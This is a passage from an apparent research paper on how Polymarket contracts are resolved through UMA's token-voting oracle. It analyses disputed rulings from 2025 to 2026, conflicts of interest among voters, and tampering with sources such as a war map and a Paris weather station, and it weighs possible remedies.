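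Nechepurenko works in the research department of Devnull FZCO, a Dubai company, and leads a research programme on leveraged event contracts that includes this paper. The paper reports no external funding. The blockchain events are public, but the paper releases only aggregate results, so anyone checking it would have to repeat much of the reconstruction.

### A list of approved proposers

In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed that UMA's token holders approve a "managed" oracle for Polymarket. Polymarket could already restrict who proposed answers and change bonds and challenge windows, but only through the program that had sent each request, which was cumbersome. The new version would let an owner and one or more request managers control these settings. Disputes would still go to UMA's voters. Token holders approved the plan on August 6, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle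 update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, and Polymarket began testing it that month.

Enforcement of the list began on September 5. Proposers originally needed at least 20 proposals to qualify. According to Polymarket Guide, some experienced proposers complained that the list drew on only three months of history, which left out longtime contributors, and that a bot specialising in sports could qualify for questions outside that specialty.

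UMA expanded the list in October. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* now requires at least five proposals over the last six months and an accuracy above 95%, so a proposer with one mistake needs at least 20 correct answers to stay on the list. Risk Labs, which develops UMA, updates the list monthly and can change the criteria at its discretion. Newcomers qualify by answering questions to which the list does not apply, so they can join only while such questions exist. In November 2026, Polymarket still told readers on its help page that anyone could propose.

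Proposers on the list now have more than $750 to lose, because a careless answer can also lose them their place and the small rewards on thousands of future questions. UMA reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. It is plausible that the list reduced both, but a comparison of two short periods cannot separate its effect from changes in the mix of questions.

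Nechepurenko's counts are consistent with some improvement. Challengers disputed 0.26% of proposals in the version that used the managed oracle, against 2.6% and 0.8% in two earlier versions. Neither earlier version used the managed oracle, yet their rates differed, so other things also affected the rate. Nechepurenko could not establish which individual requests enforced the list.

Proposing was already concentrated. In November 2025, 89 addresses made 27,378 proposals through the managed oracle, and the busiest made 45% of them. At $2 per proposal, that address would have earned about $25,000 that month. Challenges were less concentrated, with 39 addresses making 64 of them and the most active making 12.5%. Restricting proposals does less damage than restricting challenges would, because outsiders can still challenge a false answer. But they can't propose an answer if no approved proposer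 does.

### The contracts of November 2026

Polymarket is moving to a second generation of contracts, V2. UMA's documentation gave November 11, 2026 as the tentative date from which all new questions would use them. The basic sequence of proposal, challenge, reset and vote stays the same. A new UMA program called OOReporter sits between the two systems, replacing one that registered questions and opened requests in a single step. Polymarket now registers a question first, and UMA's automated system opens the request later, so UMA can filter out malformed questions before committing any reward.

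Proposers have to submit their answers through a private Risk Labs service, and the blockchain program rejects proposals sent to it directly. This is meant to prevent front-running, in which someone sees another person's proposal on its way to the blockchain and gets an identical one in first to take the reward.

Under UMA's documentation, each clarification now fully replaces the original rules and all earlier updates. The program keeps every version but does not check whether a new one preserves the question's original intent. Polymarket is responsible for preserving that intent, and proposers and voters are responsible for applying the latest text.

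Between them, the 2025 and 2026 changes give administrators the following powers:

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Set the default list of approved proposers | Risk Labs |
| Change the bond, window or proposer list for one question | Request managers |
| Receive proposals and pass them to the blockchain | Risk Labs |
| Open a request and choose its reward, bond and window | UMA's team |
| Extend a challenge window and decide when it ends | Risk Labs |
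| Replace a question's rules | Polymarket |
| Trigger settlement after the window or the vote | An approved resolver |
| Resolve a question without UMA | A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator |
| Replace the software | Administrators of OOReporter and of the managed oracle |

Most of these affect when a question settles and who may take part. For example, an automated review flags proposals that look doubtful, and Risk Labs then keeps the challenge window open for as long as its staff think necessary. A routine sports result may need only 15 minutes. The window is now two hours by default but can be shorter or longer. Longer windows should catch more errors in difficult cases, but the variation leaves traders less certain about when they will be paid.

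Polymarket's administrators can decide a question's outcome without UMA. OpenZeppelin mentions this power while describing a flaw that UMA's developers have fixed. Raising the minimum challenge window would have prevented some questions from ever getting an answer through UMA, so only the administrators could have resolved them. The earlier software also let administrators pause questions and, under certain conditions, resolve them by hand. Nechepurenko counted 17 pauses or flags and 10 other administrative actions among 350,703 recorded events, so administrators had rarely stepped in before December 2025.

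Any change to the code of the managed oracle's first version needed approval from both Polymarket and Risk Labs. UMA's voting system also has an emergency procedure that can bypass the normal vote if the system breaks down. OpenZeppelin found no critical or high-severity faults in the 2026 software, but its audit assumed that everyone with special permissions would act honestly and competently. OpenZeppelin also noted that the smart contract sets no limit on how long a question can stay open. If voters keep ruling that proposals were made too early, or the approved resolver never acts, traders' money stays locked until an administrator intervenes.

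## Disputed Polymarket votes, 2025 to 2026

Traders have protested many of UMA's rulings, and four of the best-known went wrong, or seemed to, in different ways. A false ruling contradicts the rules and the evidence, a premature one comes before the evidence can support it, and a real ambiguity leaves more than one reasonable answer.

| Contract | Reported trading | Paid out as | Classification |
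|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine mineral deal, March 2025 | About $7 million | Yes | False, after a premature proposal |
| Zelensky's suit, mid-2025 | $237 million | No | Real ambiguity |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale, June 2026 | Over $60 million | No | False under the written rule |
| Iran peace agreement, June 2026 | $345 million across all deadlines when the dispute began | Yes | Real ambiguity |

These sums are trading volume, which can be much larger than the money paid out. A Yes token that changes hands ten times at 50 cents adds $5 to the volume but pays $1 at most.

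### The Ukraine mineral deal

In early 2025, while President Donald Trump was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth, Polymarket listed a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. In March someone proposed resolving the contract to Yes, although there was no deal. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket clarified that it was too early to resolve the contract because the two sides had not reached an agreement. The proposal went to a vote after a challenge, and UMA's voters chose Yes anyway. Yes holders collected $1 a token and No holders got nothing.

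The proposal was premature because the deadline had not passed. The result also turned out to be false, since the two governments did not sign a minerals agreement until April 30, after the deadline.

Polymarket had already rejected the best argument for Yes in its clarification. The argument was that accepting the terms was enough to "agree", even without signing. Ukrainian officials had said in late February that the terms were settled, and the signing fell through only after Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House. Still, this is a strained reading, because the deal had just collapsed in public.

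According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, a single wallet swung the result by casting about 25% of the voting power. UMA still decided disputes by simple majority, so Yes also needed at least a third of the remaining votes. Those voters may have believed Yes was correct, or they may have followed a large holder to avoid the penalty for losing. Under the 65% threshold that UMA adopted two months later, the wallet would have needed more than half of the remaining stake to vote with it, even if every staker had voted.

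Polymarket admitted that the result went against its clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". In an earlier case, it had refunded traders after publicly declaring that UMA had got an answer wrong, according to a Barron's investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026).

### Zelensky's suit

Zelensky had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Polymarket's contract paid Yes holders if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. The rules named a consensus of credible reporting as the resolution source but did not define a suit.

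On June 24, 2025, Zelensky appeared at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, while others pointed to its military cut. A proposal to resolve Polymarket's market on whether he would wear a suit as Yes was challenged, and the question eventually went to UMA's voters. Polymarket told them that credible reporting had not reached a consensus, and in July they chose No. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) puts the market's trading volume at $237 million.

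The Yes side had a good case. Zelensky's jacket and trousers were cut from the same cloth, which meets the ordinary dictionary definition of a suit, and reporters had called the outfit a suit without prompting. Derek Guy, a menswear writer whom both sides cited, thought that it was technically a suit but that most people would not recognise it as one. The rules gave voters no way to choose between the technical definition and what most people would recognise. They relied on a consensus of reporters, most of whom mentioned his clothes in passing and had no reason to consider what separates a suit from a military jacket.

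One more line in the rules would have prevented the dispute. A larger stake behind the vote would not have helped, because honest, well-informed voters could still have disagreed.

### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a software company that became one of the world's largest holders of bitcoin. Its chairman, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. Polymarket listed contracts on whether the company would sell any bitcoin by various dates, including May 31, 2026.

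According to Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the contract would pay Yes if the company sold any bitcoin before the end of the date in its title, Eastern time, and No otherwise. The primary source was information from the company and blockchain data, and the secondary source was a consensus of credible reporting.

Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that someone had proposed No as the answer to Polymarket's contract on a Strategy bitcoin sale before anyone noticed the filing. The filing sent the price of Yes to 81 cents within hours. Later that day Polymarket added a note to the rules that ended, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify,"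 and the price collapsed. Traders challenged the first No proposal and then a second, and the question went to a vote. On June 3, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

The Defiant put trading in the May contract at more than $60 million during the dispute, while Cross gives $175.2 million, which may cover later trading or the whole series. One trader had bought 49,695 Yes tokens for about $35,000, or 70 cents each. The tokens would have paid $49,695 if the contract had resolved to Yes, but they paid nothing.

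Another trader, willo2, reported losing $500,000. Willo2 had started with $5,000 after seeing Strategy move about $30 million of bitcoin to an exchange, then bought heavily once the filing confirmed a sale. The trader suspected that insiders had sold to people like willo2 before changing the rules. The timing of the note is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it.

Under the rule as written, No was the wrong result. The rule was about when the company sold, and the company reported in its own filing that it sold before the deadline. The rules listed which sources counted as proof, but the original wording did not require the proof to exist by May 31.

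The best argument for No is the practical one that if a later disclosure can always turn a No into a Yes, the contract can never safely pay No, because a sale could come to light months afterwards. Experienced Polymarket traders also knew of an informal convention that evidence has to appear before the deadline. It would be sensible for Polymarket to make this a written rule, but announcing it after the filing was a poor decision, because newcomers had already paid up to 81 cents for tokens that seemed certain to pay a dollar. Polymarket could also have allowed a few days after the deadline for disclosures without leaving the contract open indefinitely.

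The other contracts in the series, which both sides cited, support neither side. The June 30 and December 31 contracts paid Yes, which is correct whether the relevant date is the sale or the filing.

Polymarket bears most of the responsibility because it added the note to the rules. UMA's voters then had to either follow the note or overrule the company that had written the contract. They followed it, although it was probably wrong. In the Ukraine case, voters had ignored a correct clarification. Polymarket's policy against changing a question's intent gave traders little protection, because no independent party enforces it.

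Two holders of Yes tokens, William Wood and Thomas Bush, filed suit on July 3 in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, which is a trial court. They sued two companies that operate as Polymarket, along with its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief, Matthew Modabber. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege that Polymarket broke its contract with them by adding a requirement that the sale be public by the deadline. They also allege unjust enrichment, bad faith, deceptive practices and false advertising.

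The plaintiffs want the $1 each Yes token would have paid, plus legal costs. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) adds that they seek triple damages and an injunction. The complaint targets the note, which Polymarket wrote itself, though the company could answer that UMA's voters decided the payout. Polymarket had not responded publicly when the two outlets reported the suit in July, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

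### The Iran peace agreement

Less than two weeks after the Strategy vote, UMA's voters had to decide a larger dispute, over a series of Polymarket contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, the nearest being June 15. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the deal had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements did not count. The rules also required an official signing or clear public confirmation by both governments.

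On Sunday, June 14, Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. Someone proposed Yes that night, and a challenge came quickly. Dina reported that more than $345 million had traded across the series by Monday. *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese report by 杨, put the June 15 contract's share at about $66 million. Two days later, The Block reported more than $120 million for the same contract. Trading had stayed open, and much of the new money was probably a bet on how UMA would rule.

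The memorandum supported both sides. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes one passage declaring "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and another committing the two countries to reach a final agreement within 60 days. Yes traders relied on the first passage. No traders replied that a text promising a final agreement cannot itself be that agreement, and that it left Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions unsettled.

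Trump signed the document at a ceremony in France on June 17, two days after the deadline and while the vote was still open. That day he called it a memorandum of understanding and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

More than 99% of the voting power backed Yes while the vote was under way, and Yes won. Holders of Yes tokens on the June 15 contract received $1 each. Struct's *Will Trump physically sign US x Iran deal* (2026), a page of blockchain trading data, lists the contracts for June 30, July 31, August 31 and December 31 at 100% Yes as well. Trading across the series eventually totaled $478.9 million.

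Whether the deal was permanent is ambiguous. The rule concerned what the agreement declared, and this agreement declared a permanent end to military operations but was otherwise provisional. Later fighting doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the contract did not require the peace to last.

The losers' best argument is about the date. Omer Aganihu, a trader who lost about $2,300, told the Israeli financial newspaper Calcalist, as Ynet reports, that nobody published a signed agreement before June 17 and that the US government never issued the official confirmation the rules required. If Trump's post does not count as confirmation, the June 15 contract should have paid No even if the later ones paid Yes. Yes voters had to treat his post announcing a completed deal as a government's confirmation of it. That is defensible because Trump routinely announces policy this way, but it is the weakest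 part of their case.

Aganihu also found that the largest of the 565 voters held 16.7% of the voting power and that the top seven, who all chose Yes, together held 50.3%. Ynet concluded that seven people had effectively decided the outcome, but the near-unanimous result makes that hard to accept. If Yes had 99% of the vote, it had about 98% of the votes cast by everyone outside the top seven. The seven could have blocked Yes by voting No, which would have left it below the required 65%, but they could not have passed it alone. Smaller voters may still have chosen Yes because they expected the large ones to.

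Aganihu found at least three wallets that appeared to have bet on Yes and voted for it. A group of losing traders threatened to sue. Polymarket did not respond to Calcalist's request for comment.

### Voters with money on the result

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of how often this happens. Its reporters used public blockchain data to link UMA voters to Polymarket accounts over the previous year, then checked whether those accounts held positions in the contracts under dispute. Yellow and Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarise the findings:

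- At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts.
- In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

The first figure matters least, because having a Polymarket account does not give a voter a conflict of interest in a particular dispute. The second figure is a minimum, since voters can bet from a wallet that has no visible connection to the one they vote with. It also counts a voter with $20 at stake the same as one with $200,000.

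Devor published a similar investigation a few days earlier and found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had decided over four months, 36 (72%) had voters with active bets on the result. In every case their votes matched their bets. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 72% and the other investigation's rate of about 20%. The two investigations covered different periods and may have linked wallets in different ways, so the true rate is uncertain.

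UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied to Devor that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a vote and that its system spreads authority across the market.

A match between a bet and a vote does not prove that the bet caused the vote. Someone who reads the rules carefully and concludes the answer is No has good reason to buy No tokens and then vote No. Stronger evidence would be that voters with positions were more likely than other voters to support the weaker reading of the rules, or that they changed their votes after changing their bets. Neither investigation reported testing for either pattern.

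Lambur's claim is easier to check, because the votes can be recounted without those of people who held positions. Suppose 20 million UMA are staked and 16 million back the winner. If 2 million of those belong to people with positions, the other 14 million are still 70% of the stake and the answer passes. If 4 million do, the other 12 million are only 60%, and the question goes to another round.

Such a count would still miss influence on other voters. In March 2026 a $12 million contract depended on whether Trump had talked to Chinese President Xi Jinping that month. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. Devor reports that the price of Yes climbed as high as 96.5 cents after a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for Yes on Discord. Polymarket then stated in a note that credible reporting had reached no consensus. Dozens of voters switched, and the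 contract paid No. The announcement and the note clearly mattered, though the votes of two No holders who voted No may not have.

The penalties for voting against a verifiable outcome are small, although Polymarket also told Devor that they create "strong financial disincentives". If 20 million UMA are staked, a voter with 10% of them has 2 million, worth about $1 million at the May 2026 price of 51 cents. Backing a losing answer would cost that voter 0.1% of the stake, or roughly $1,000, which would hardly deter someone with $100,000 riding on the result. A 10% drop in UMA's price would cost the same voter far more, about $100,000. But the price had already fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, and it is hard to predict how much further one bad ruling would lower it.

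Some voters defend voting on contracts in which they hold positions. UMA.rocks is a pool that lets token holders delegate their votes for an advertised yield of about 21% a year. Domer, a well-known professional trader, wrote in April that the pool had become UMA's most influential voter and that the people making its decisions held positions in the contracts they judged. The pool later removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict was "morons with no conflict of interest".

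Scout has a point about expertise, because people who trade a contract are more likely to have read its rules. But they could argue their case on Discord without voting. Requiring voters to disclose their positions would help others judge those arguments, though UMA could not force anyone to reveal a second wallet.

### The argument over token voting

UMA's defenders first point out that its votes are rare. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its contracts had reached a vote in the previous year. That figure accurately measures frequency, but the contracts that reach a vote tend to be the difficult ones, and some are very large. Devor also reports that the monthly number of votes on Polymarket contracts more than tripled in a year, to 354 in March 2026.

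The second defence is that no single company decides the outcome, which gives traders some protection against an operator that might favour itself or its largest customers. Chepkova notes that adopting UMA in 2022 also strengthened Polymarket's claim to be a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator.

The disputes of 2026 weaken this defence. In the Strategy and Trump-Xi cases, Polymarket wrote a note and the voters followed it, so the company largely determined the answer without formally giving it. Where voters do act independently, a few of them have most of the power. A Bloomberg analysis quoted by Cross found that nine wallets accounted for about half of the UMA that had voted on Polymarket questions over three years, and that they almost always voted together and for the winning answer. Agreement alone is weak evidence of collusion, since many votes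 concern easy questions, such as whether a match had finished. But with that share of the vote, the nine could block almost any answer they disliked.

Buying control of a vote would not be very expensive for an outsider either. With 20 million UMA staked, the 13 million needed to pass an answer were worth about $6.6 million at the May price. Buying that many would raise the price, so the real cost would be higher, perhaps much higher. Still, the sum is modest compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars traded on some contracts, and the buyer would keep the tokens afterwards. No public evidence on these four disputes points to a purchase on that scale.

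Defenders also say that losing bettors always complain. Every contract has losers, and many will sincerely believe that the rules were on their side, so neither their anger nor the size of their online audience is good evidence of a mistake. (Willo2's thread about the Strategy contract drew more than 1.5 million views.) Complaints should be judged against the text of the rules, and some hold up. Yellow reports that Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the vote was for treating that as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm's complaint was about who had signed, which anyone could check. In the Ukraine case, Polymarket agreed with the losers.

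Critics disagree about who should judge instead. Nic Carter, a founding partner of the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, thinks Polymarket should rule on its own contracts. That would make someone accountable, but it would also have given Polymarket the final word on the Strategy contract after it had written the note about it. Coplan has called the current process "messy" and promised improvements, but by June a plan to improve or replace it with help from Eigen Labs, another blockchain company, was on hold.

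Disputes have continued since Polymarket's November changes. On December 6, 2026, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported a dispute over a contract on the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator. The contract pays Yes if, by the end of the year, bitcoin leaves any wallet that Arkham, a blockchain data company, labels as Satoshi's. Traders had challenged two Yes proposals, and the result was still open. A Yes proposal could be correct as soon as a qualifying transaction occurs, but a No proposal cannot be correct until the deadline passes. Under the rules, a transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label or attributes the wallet to someone else, so the payout may depend on a private company's opinion of who owns the wallet.

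## Tampering with the source a contract names

The Satoshi contract is one of many on Polymarket that depend on a single outside record. If the rules name one map or one thermometer and someone alters that record, the oracle can report it accurately and the contract will still pay the wrong side. Between November 2025 and April 2026, someone changed a map used to settle a contract about a war, bettors threatened a reporter whose story was keeping them from a payout, and France's weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering at an airport station.

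### A road junction in Myrnohrad

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15, 2025. The rules, which Struct reproduces, based settlement on an online map kept by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Yes won if the map showed any part of the junction in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time that day, even if Ukraine later retook it.

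404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the Institute for the Study of War's (ISW) map showed a Russian advance, which disappeared after a Polymarket contract resolved. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" was made on the night of November 15–16 and was gone before work began the next day. 404 Media dates the advance earlier, to about 10:48 UTC on November 15, which was early morning in Washington.

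Polymarket paid the Yes holders even though there was little sign that Russian troops had advanced that far. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents per token. It also reports that $1.3 million was wagered. Struct shows $289,000 in trading by 576 traders for the November 15 deadline, so the larger figure may include other deadlines.

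On November 18, ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this. In its statement, ISW did not mention betting or say who had made the edit.

The payout was probably wrong even under the contract's own rules, which excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map". An unapproved edit that disappeared by morning fits that description. The argument for paying Yes is that the clause was meant for display faults, and that traders would otherwise call every unwelcome change an error. But ISW itself disowned this change, although its statement came two days after the deadline. Anyone checking the map that night would have seen only a red junction.

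### A missile near Beit Shemesh

In March 2026, bettors tried and failed to get a news report changed. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel on March 10. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if their debris caused damage, and the contract would resolve to No if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

That day Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and injured nobody. The Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no strike, so his report became important evidence for Yes.

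Fabian (2026) reports in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that strangers then emailed him asking for a correction saying only interceptor debris had fallen. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a person using the name Haim threatened Fabian and his family, writing that if he made the bettors lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you".

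Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Its spokesperson did not answer the newspaper's questions about whether the company could help identify suspects or prevent further interference.

Bettors had about $200,000 at stake when March 10 ended, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). They added another $7 million while UMA's voters debated the answer. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if the answer was Yes, and two others about $400,000 each if it was No. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, which may be trading volume rather than money at stake.

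The threats do not appear to have changed the payout. Yes was trading at 99.75 cents on March 15, according to Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026). MEXC's *War and Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the contract as resolved to Yes three days later, but it is a reposted trade blog and therefore a weak source. Yes was probably the correct outcome, since Fabian cited the size of the explosion and verbal confirmation from the military, although a military spokesperson had nothing to add when the Post asked.

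### A temperature reading in Paris

Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris used readings from an automatic weather station that the national forecaster, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the station's readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, setting the day's high both times. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on April 15 the temperature had fallen from an earlier high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it climbed to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

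Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. That is good evidence of interference, but it does not establish who was responsible. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam.

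The two contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets, and each attracted more than double the usual amount. One trader staked $119 on the April 15 contract (WMOT, 2026) and collected $21,398 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, 2026). Reports differ on whether the trader had bet on a high of 22°C or against one of 18°C. The win gives investigators a reason to look at the trader, but it doesn't prove that the trader tampered with the station or knew that anyone had.

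If the late jump was false, the true high was 18.8°C and Polymarket paid the wrong people. On April 19, Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to data from another airport, Le Bourget. It did not respond to questions about the bets, and on April 23 airport police and court officials also declined to comment. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that in July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket.

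### Why more stake does not help

The condition for a secure vote, aW ≥ G, compares the cost of a controlling stake (aW) with the most that a false result can earn (G). Let C be the cost of corrupting the record instead, including the risk of prison. A cheat needs only the cheaper of the two, so the condition becomes

min(aW, C) ≥ G.

Adding stake raises only the cost of controlling a vote. If the price of UMA's token doubled, that cost would about double, but the map and the thermometer would be no harder to tamper with.

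Honest voters cannot correct for a tampered source if the rules tell them to report what that source showed. A voter who suspected tampering and voted against the record would be breaking the rules. Slashing makes the problem worse because it would penalize that voter if the others followed the rules, even if the suspicion was correct. The Block reported that the trader willo2 made a similar complaint about the Strategy contract, writing on X that UMA's voters are "forced to ratify" a result they find ridiculous if Polymarket's rules require it.

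Voters have more freedom when the rules exclude errors or ask for a consensus of reporting. They could weigh Fabian's report against other evidence, for example. But an exclusion only helps if somebody discovers the error before the payout.

### The people who keep the record

UMA pays its proposers and stakers. ISW, Météo-France and Fabian had no part in these rewards, though the contracts depended on their work.

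ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting and does not consent to it. DeepState, the Ukrainian project whose map Polymarket names as a backup, had not agreed either. Meduza (2025) reports that DeepState objected after Polyglobe displayed its map, and that Polyglobe's operator apologised and removed the map. In November 2025 Polymarket had about 97 active contracts on the war, with $96.8 million in volume, according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*. Several of these contracts named the ISW and DeepState maps.

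People protect a record according to how much a mistake would harm them and their usual readers. ISW can revise its map throughout the working day, which is reasonable for readers following the war but risky for a contract that pays on whatever the map shows at midnight. Fabian told the Post that he would not usually follow up on a minor blast, because the difference between a warhead and debris matters to few people who haven't bet on it. When millions of dollars depend on such a detail, whoever keeps the record has to deal with the threats, bribes and suspicion, and nobody pays for the extra checking or security.

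Tampering with a source can harm people who have never placed a bet. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd Paris readings, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same station for takeoffs and landings.

In August 2026, Kalshi announced that The Weather Company had agreed to provide data to verify some of Kalshi's weather contracts and to show Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). Such an agreement could settle in advance who checks a suspicious reading and when a figure becomes final. It would also give the source a business interest in the market, which might make it slower to admit a mistake. The Paris complaint suggests that someone with access to a weather instrument could manipulate these markets, although the article's headline calls them "nearly impossible to insider trade".

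Prediction markets' deals with news publishers mostly involve putting odds into news coverage. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) names CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and Yahoo Finance among the partners, but not The Times of Israel. It notes that who pays whom remains largely undisclosed.

### What the remedies cost

The Myrnohrad rules named three sources, but they were backups and not checks on one another. DeepState's map counted only if ISW's was unavailable, and a false map was still available. A contract gains protection only if it compares its sources, and then the method of combining them matters. With three independent sources:

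| Rule for paying Yes | False sources needed for a wrong Yes | False or silent sources needed for a wrong No |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 3 |
| Two must agree | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two out of three sources to agree is sensible for most contracts. A temperature contract can get the same protection by using the median of several stations, whereas moving it from Charles de Gaulle to Le Bourget still leaves it dependent on one airport. Using several sources delays settlement until a second one reports, and it rules out places with only one station or map.

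The sources must also be independent, because several outlets repeating one reporter amount to a single source. One of the emails to Fabian complained that The Economic Times, an Indian news site, was already quoting him. Honest sources can also disagree. On October 29, 2025, ISW's map showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not, according to Responsible Statecraft. Some traders saw this as manipulation, but front lines are hard to establish, and a rule requiring the sources to agree would have delayed that contract's settlement.

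A delay for corrections would have been enough for the Myrnohrad map. Since the incident, ISW has marked its map when the day's changes are final, and a contract could wait for that mark. The Paris case would have needed a longer delay, because Météo-France confirmed its complaint to CNN only on April 23, eight days after the second jump and 17 days after the first.

Waiting a week loses little interest, about 0.08 cents on a $1 token at 4% a year. The delay costs more for people who trade daily contracts and reuse their money. Someone who puts $1,000 into a new contract every day would need about $8,000 if each payout took an extra week.

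Trading should stop while an outcome is disputed. In the missile case it stayed open, and traders added about 35 times the original $200,000 during the dispute, which gave more people a reason to threaten Fabian. A halt would leave some holders unable to sell, but that seems better than raising the stakes on a single reporter's work.

Contract writers also need to set the deadline for confirmation carefully. According to CryptoRank's *Iran military action against Israel on...?* (2026), contracts in the same series that opened on March 17 allowed three calendar days for confirmation and then paid No, even if confirmation came later. This limits how long traders wait, but it rewards No holders who can keep a source from confirming the event before the deadline.

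Limits on position size reduce what any one person can gain by interfering. They have to cap the payout rather than the stake, since the Paris trader staked only $119. Even a $10,000 cap would have let that trader collect 84 times the stake. A cap would have reduced the potential gain more in the missile contract, where single positions were worth over $1 million. Limits low enough to deter interference would also keep out businesses that want to insure against bad weather, a use that Kalshi promotes. And they work only if the platform knows which accounts belong to the same person.

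The remaining option is to refuse contracts that one person can decide. In April 2026, Polymarket removed a contract on the rescue of an American airman shot down over Iran, saying it did not meet the company's "integrity standards" (Fortune, 2026). Its guidelines also prohibit trades on anything that would affect the outcome. That rule can bar the keeper of a record from betting, but it does not protect the keeper from other people's threats.

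Two bills introduced in the US Congress in March would ban contracts based on their subject. The DEATH BETS Act would bar federally registered exchanges from listing contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths, and the BETS OFF Act would ban contracts on sensitive government operations. Neither bill targets contracts like the one on the Paris temperature, although its source was as exposed to tampering as the Ukraine map.

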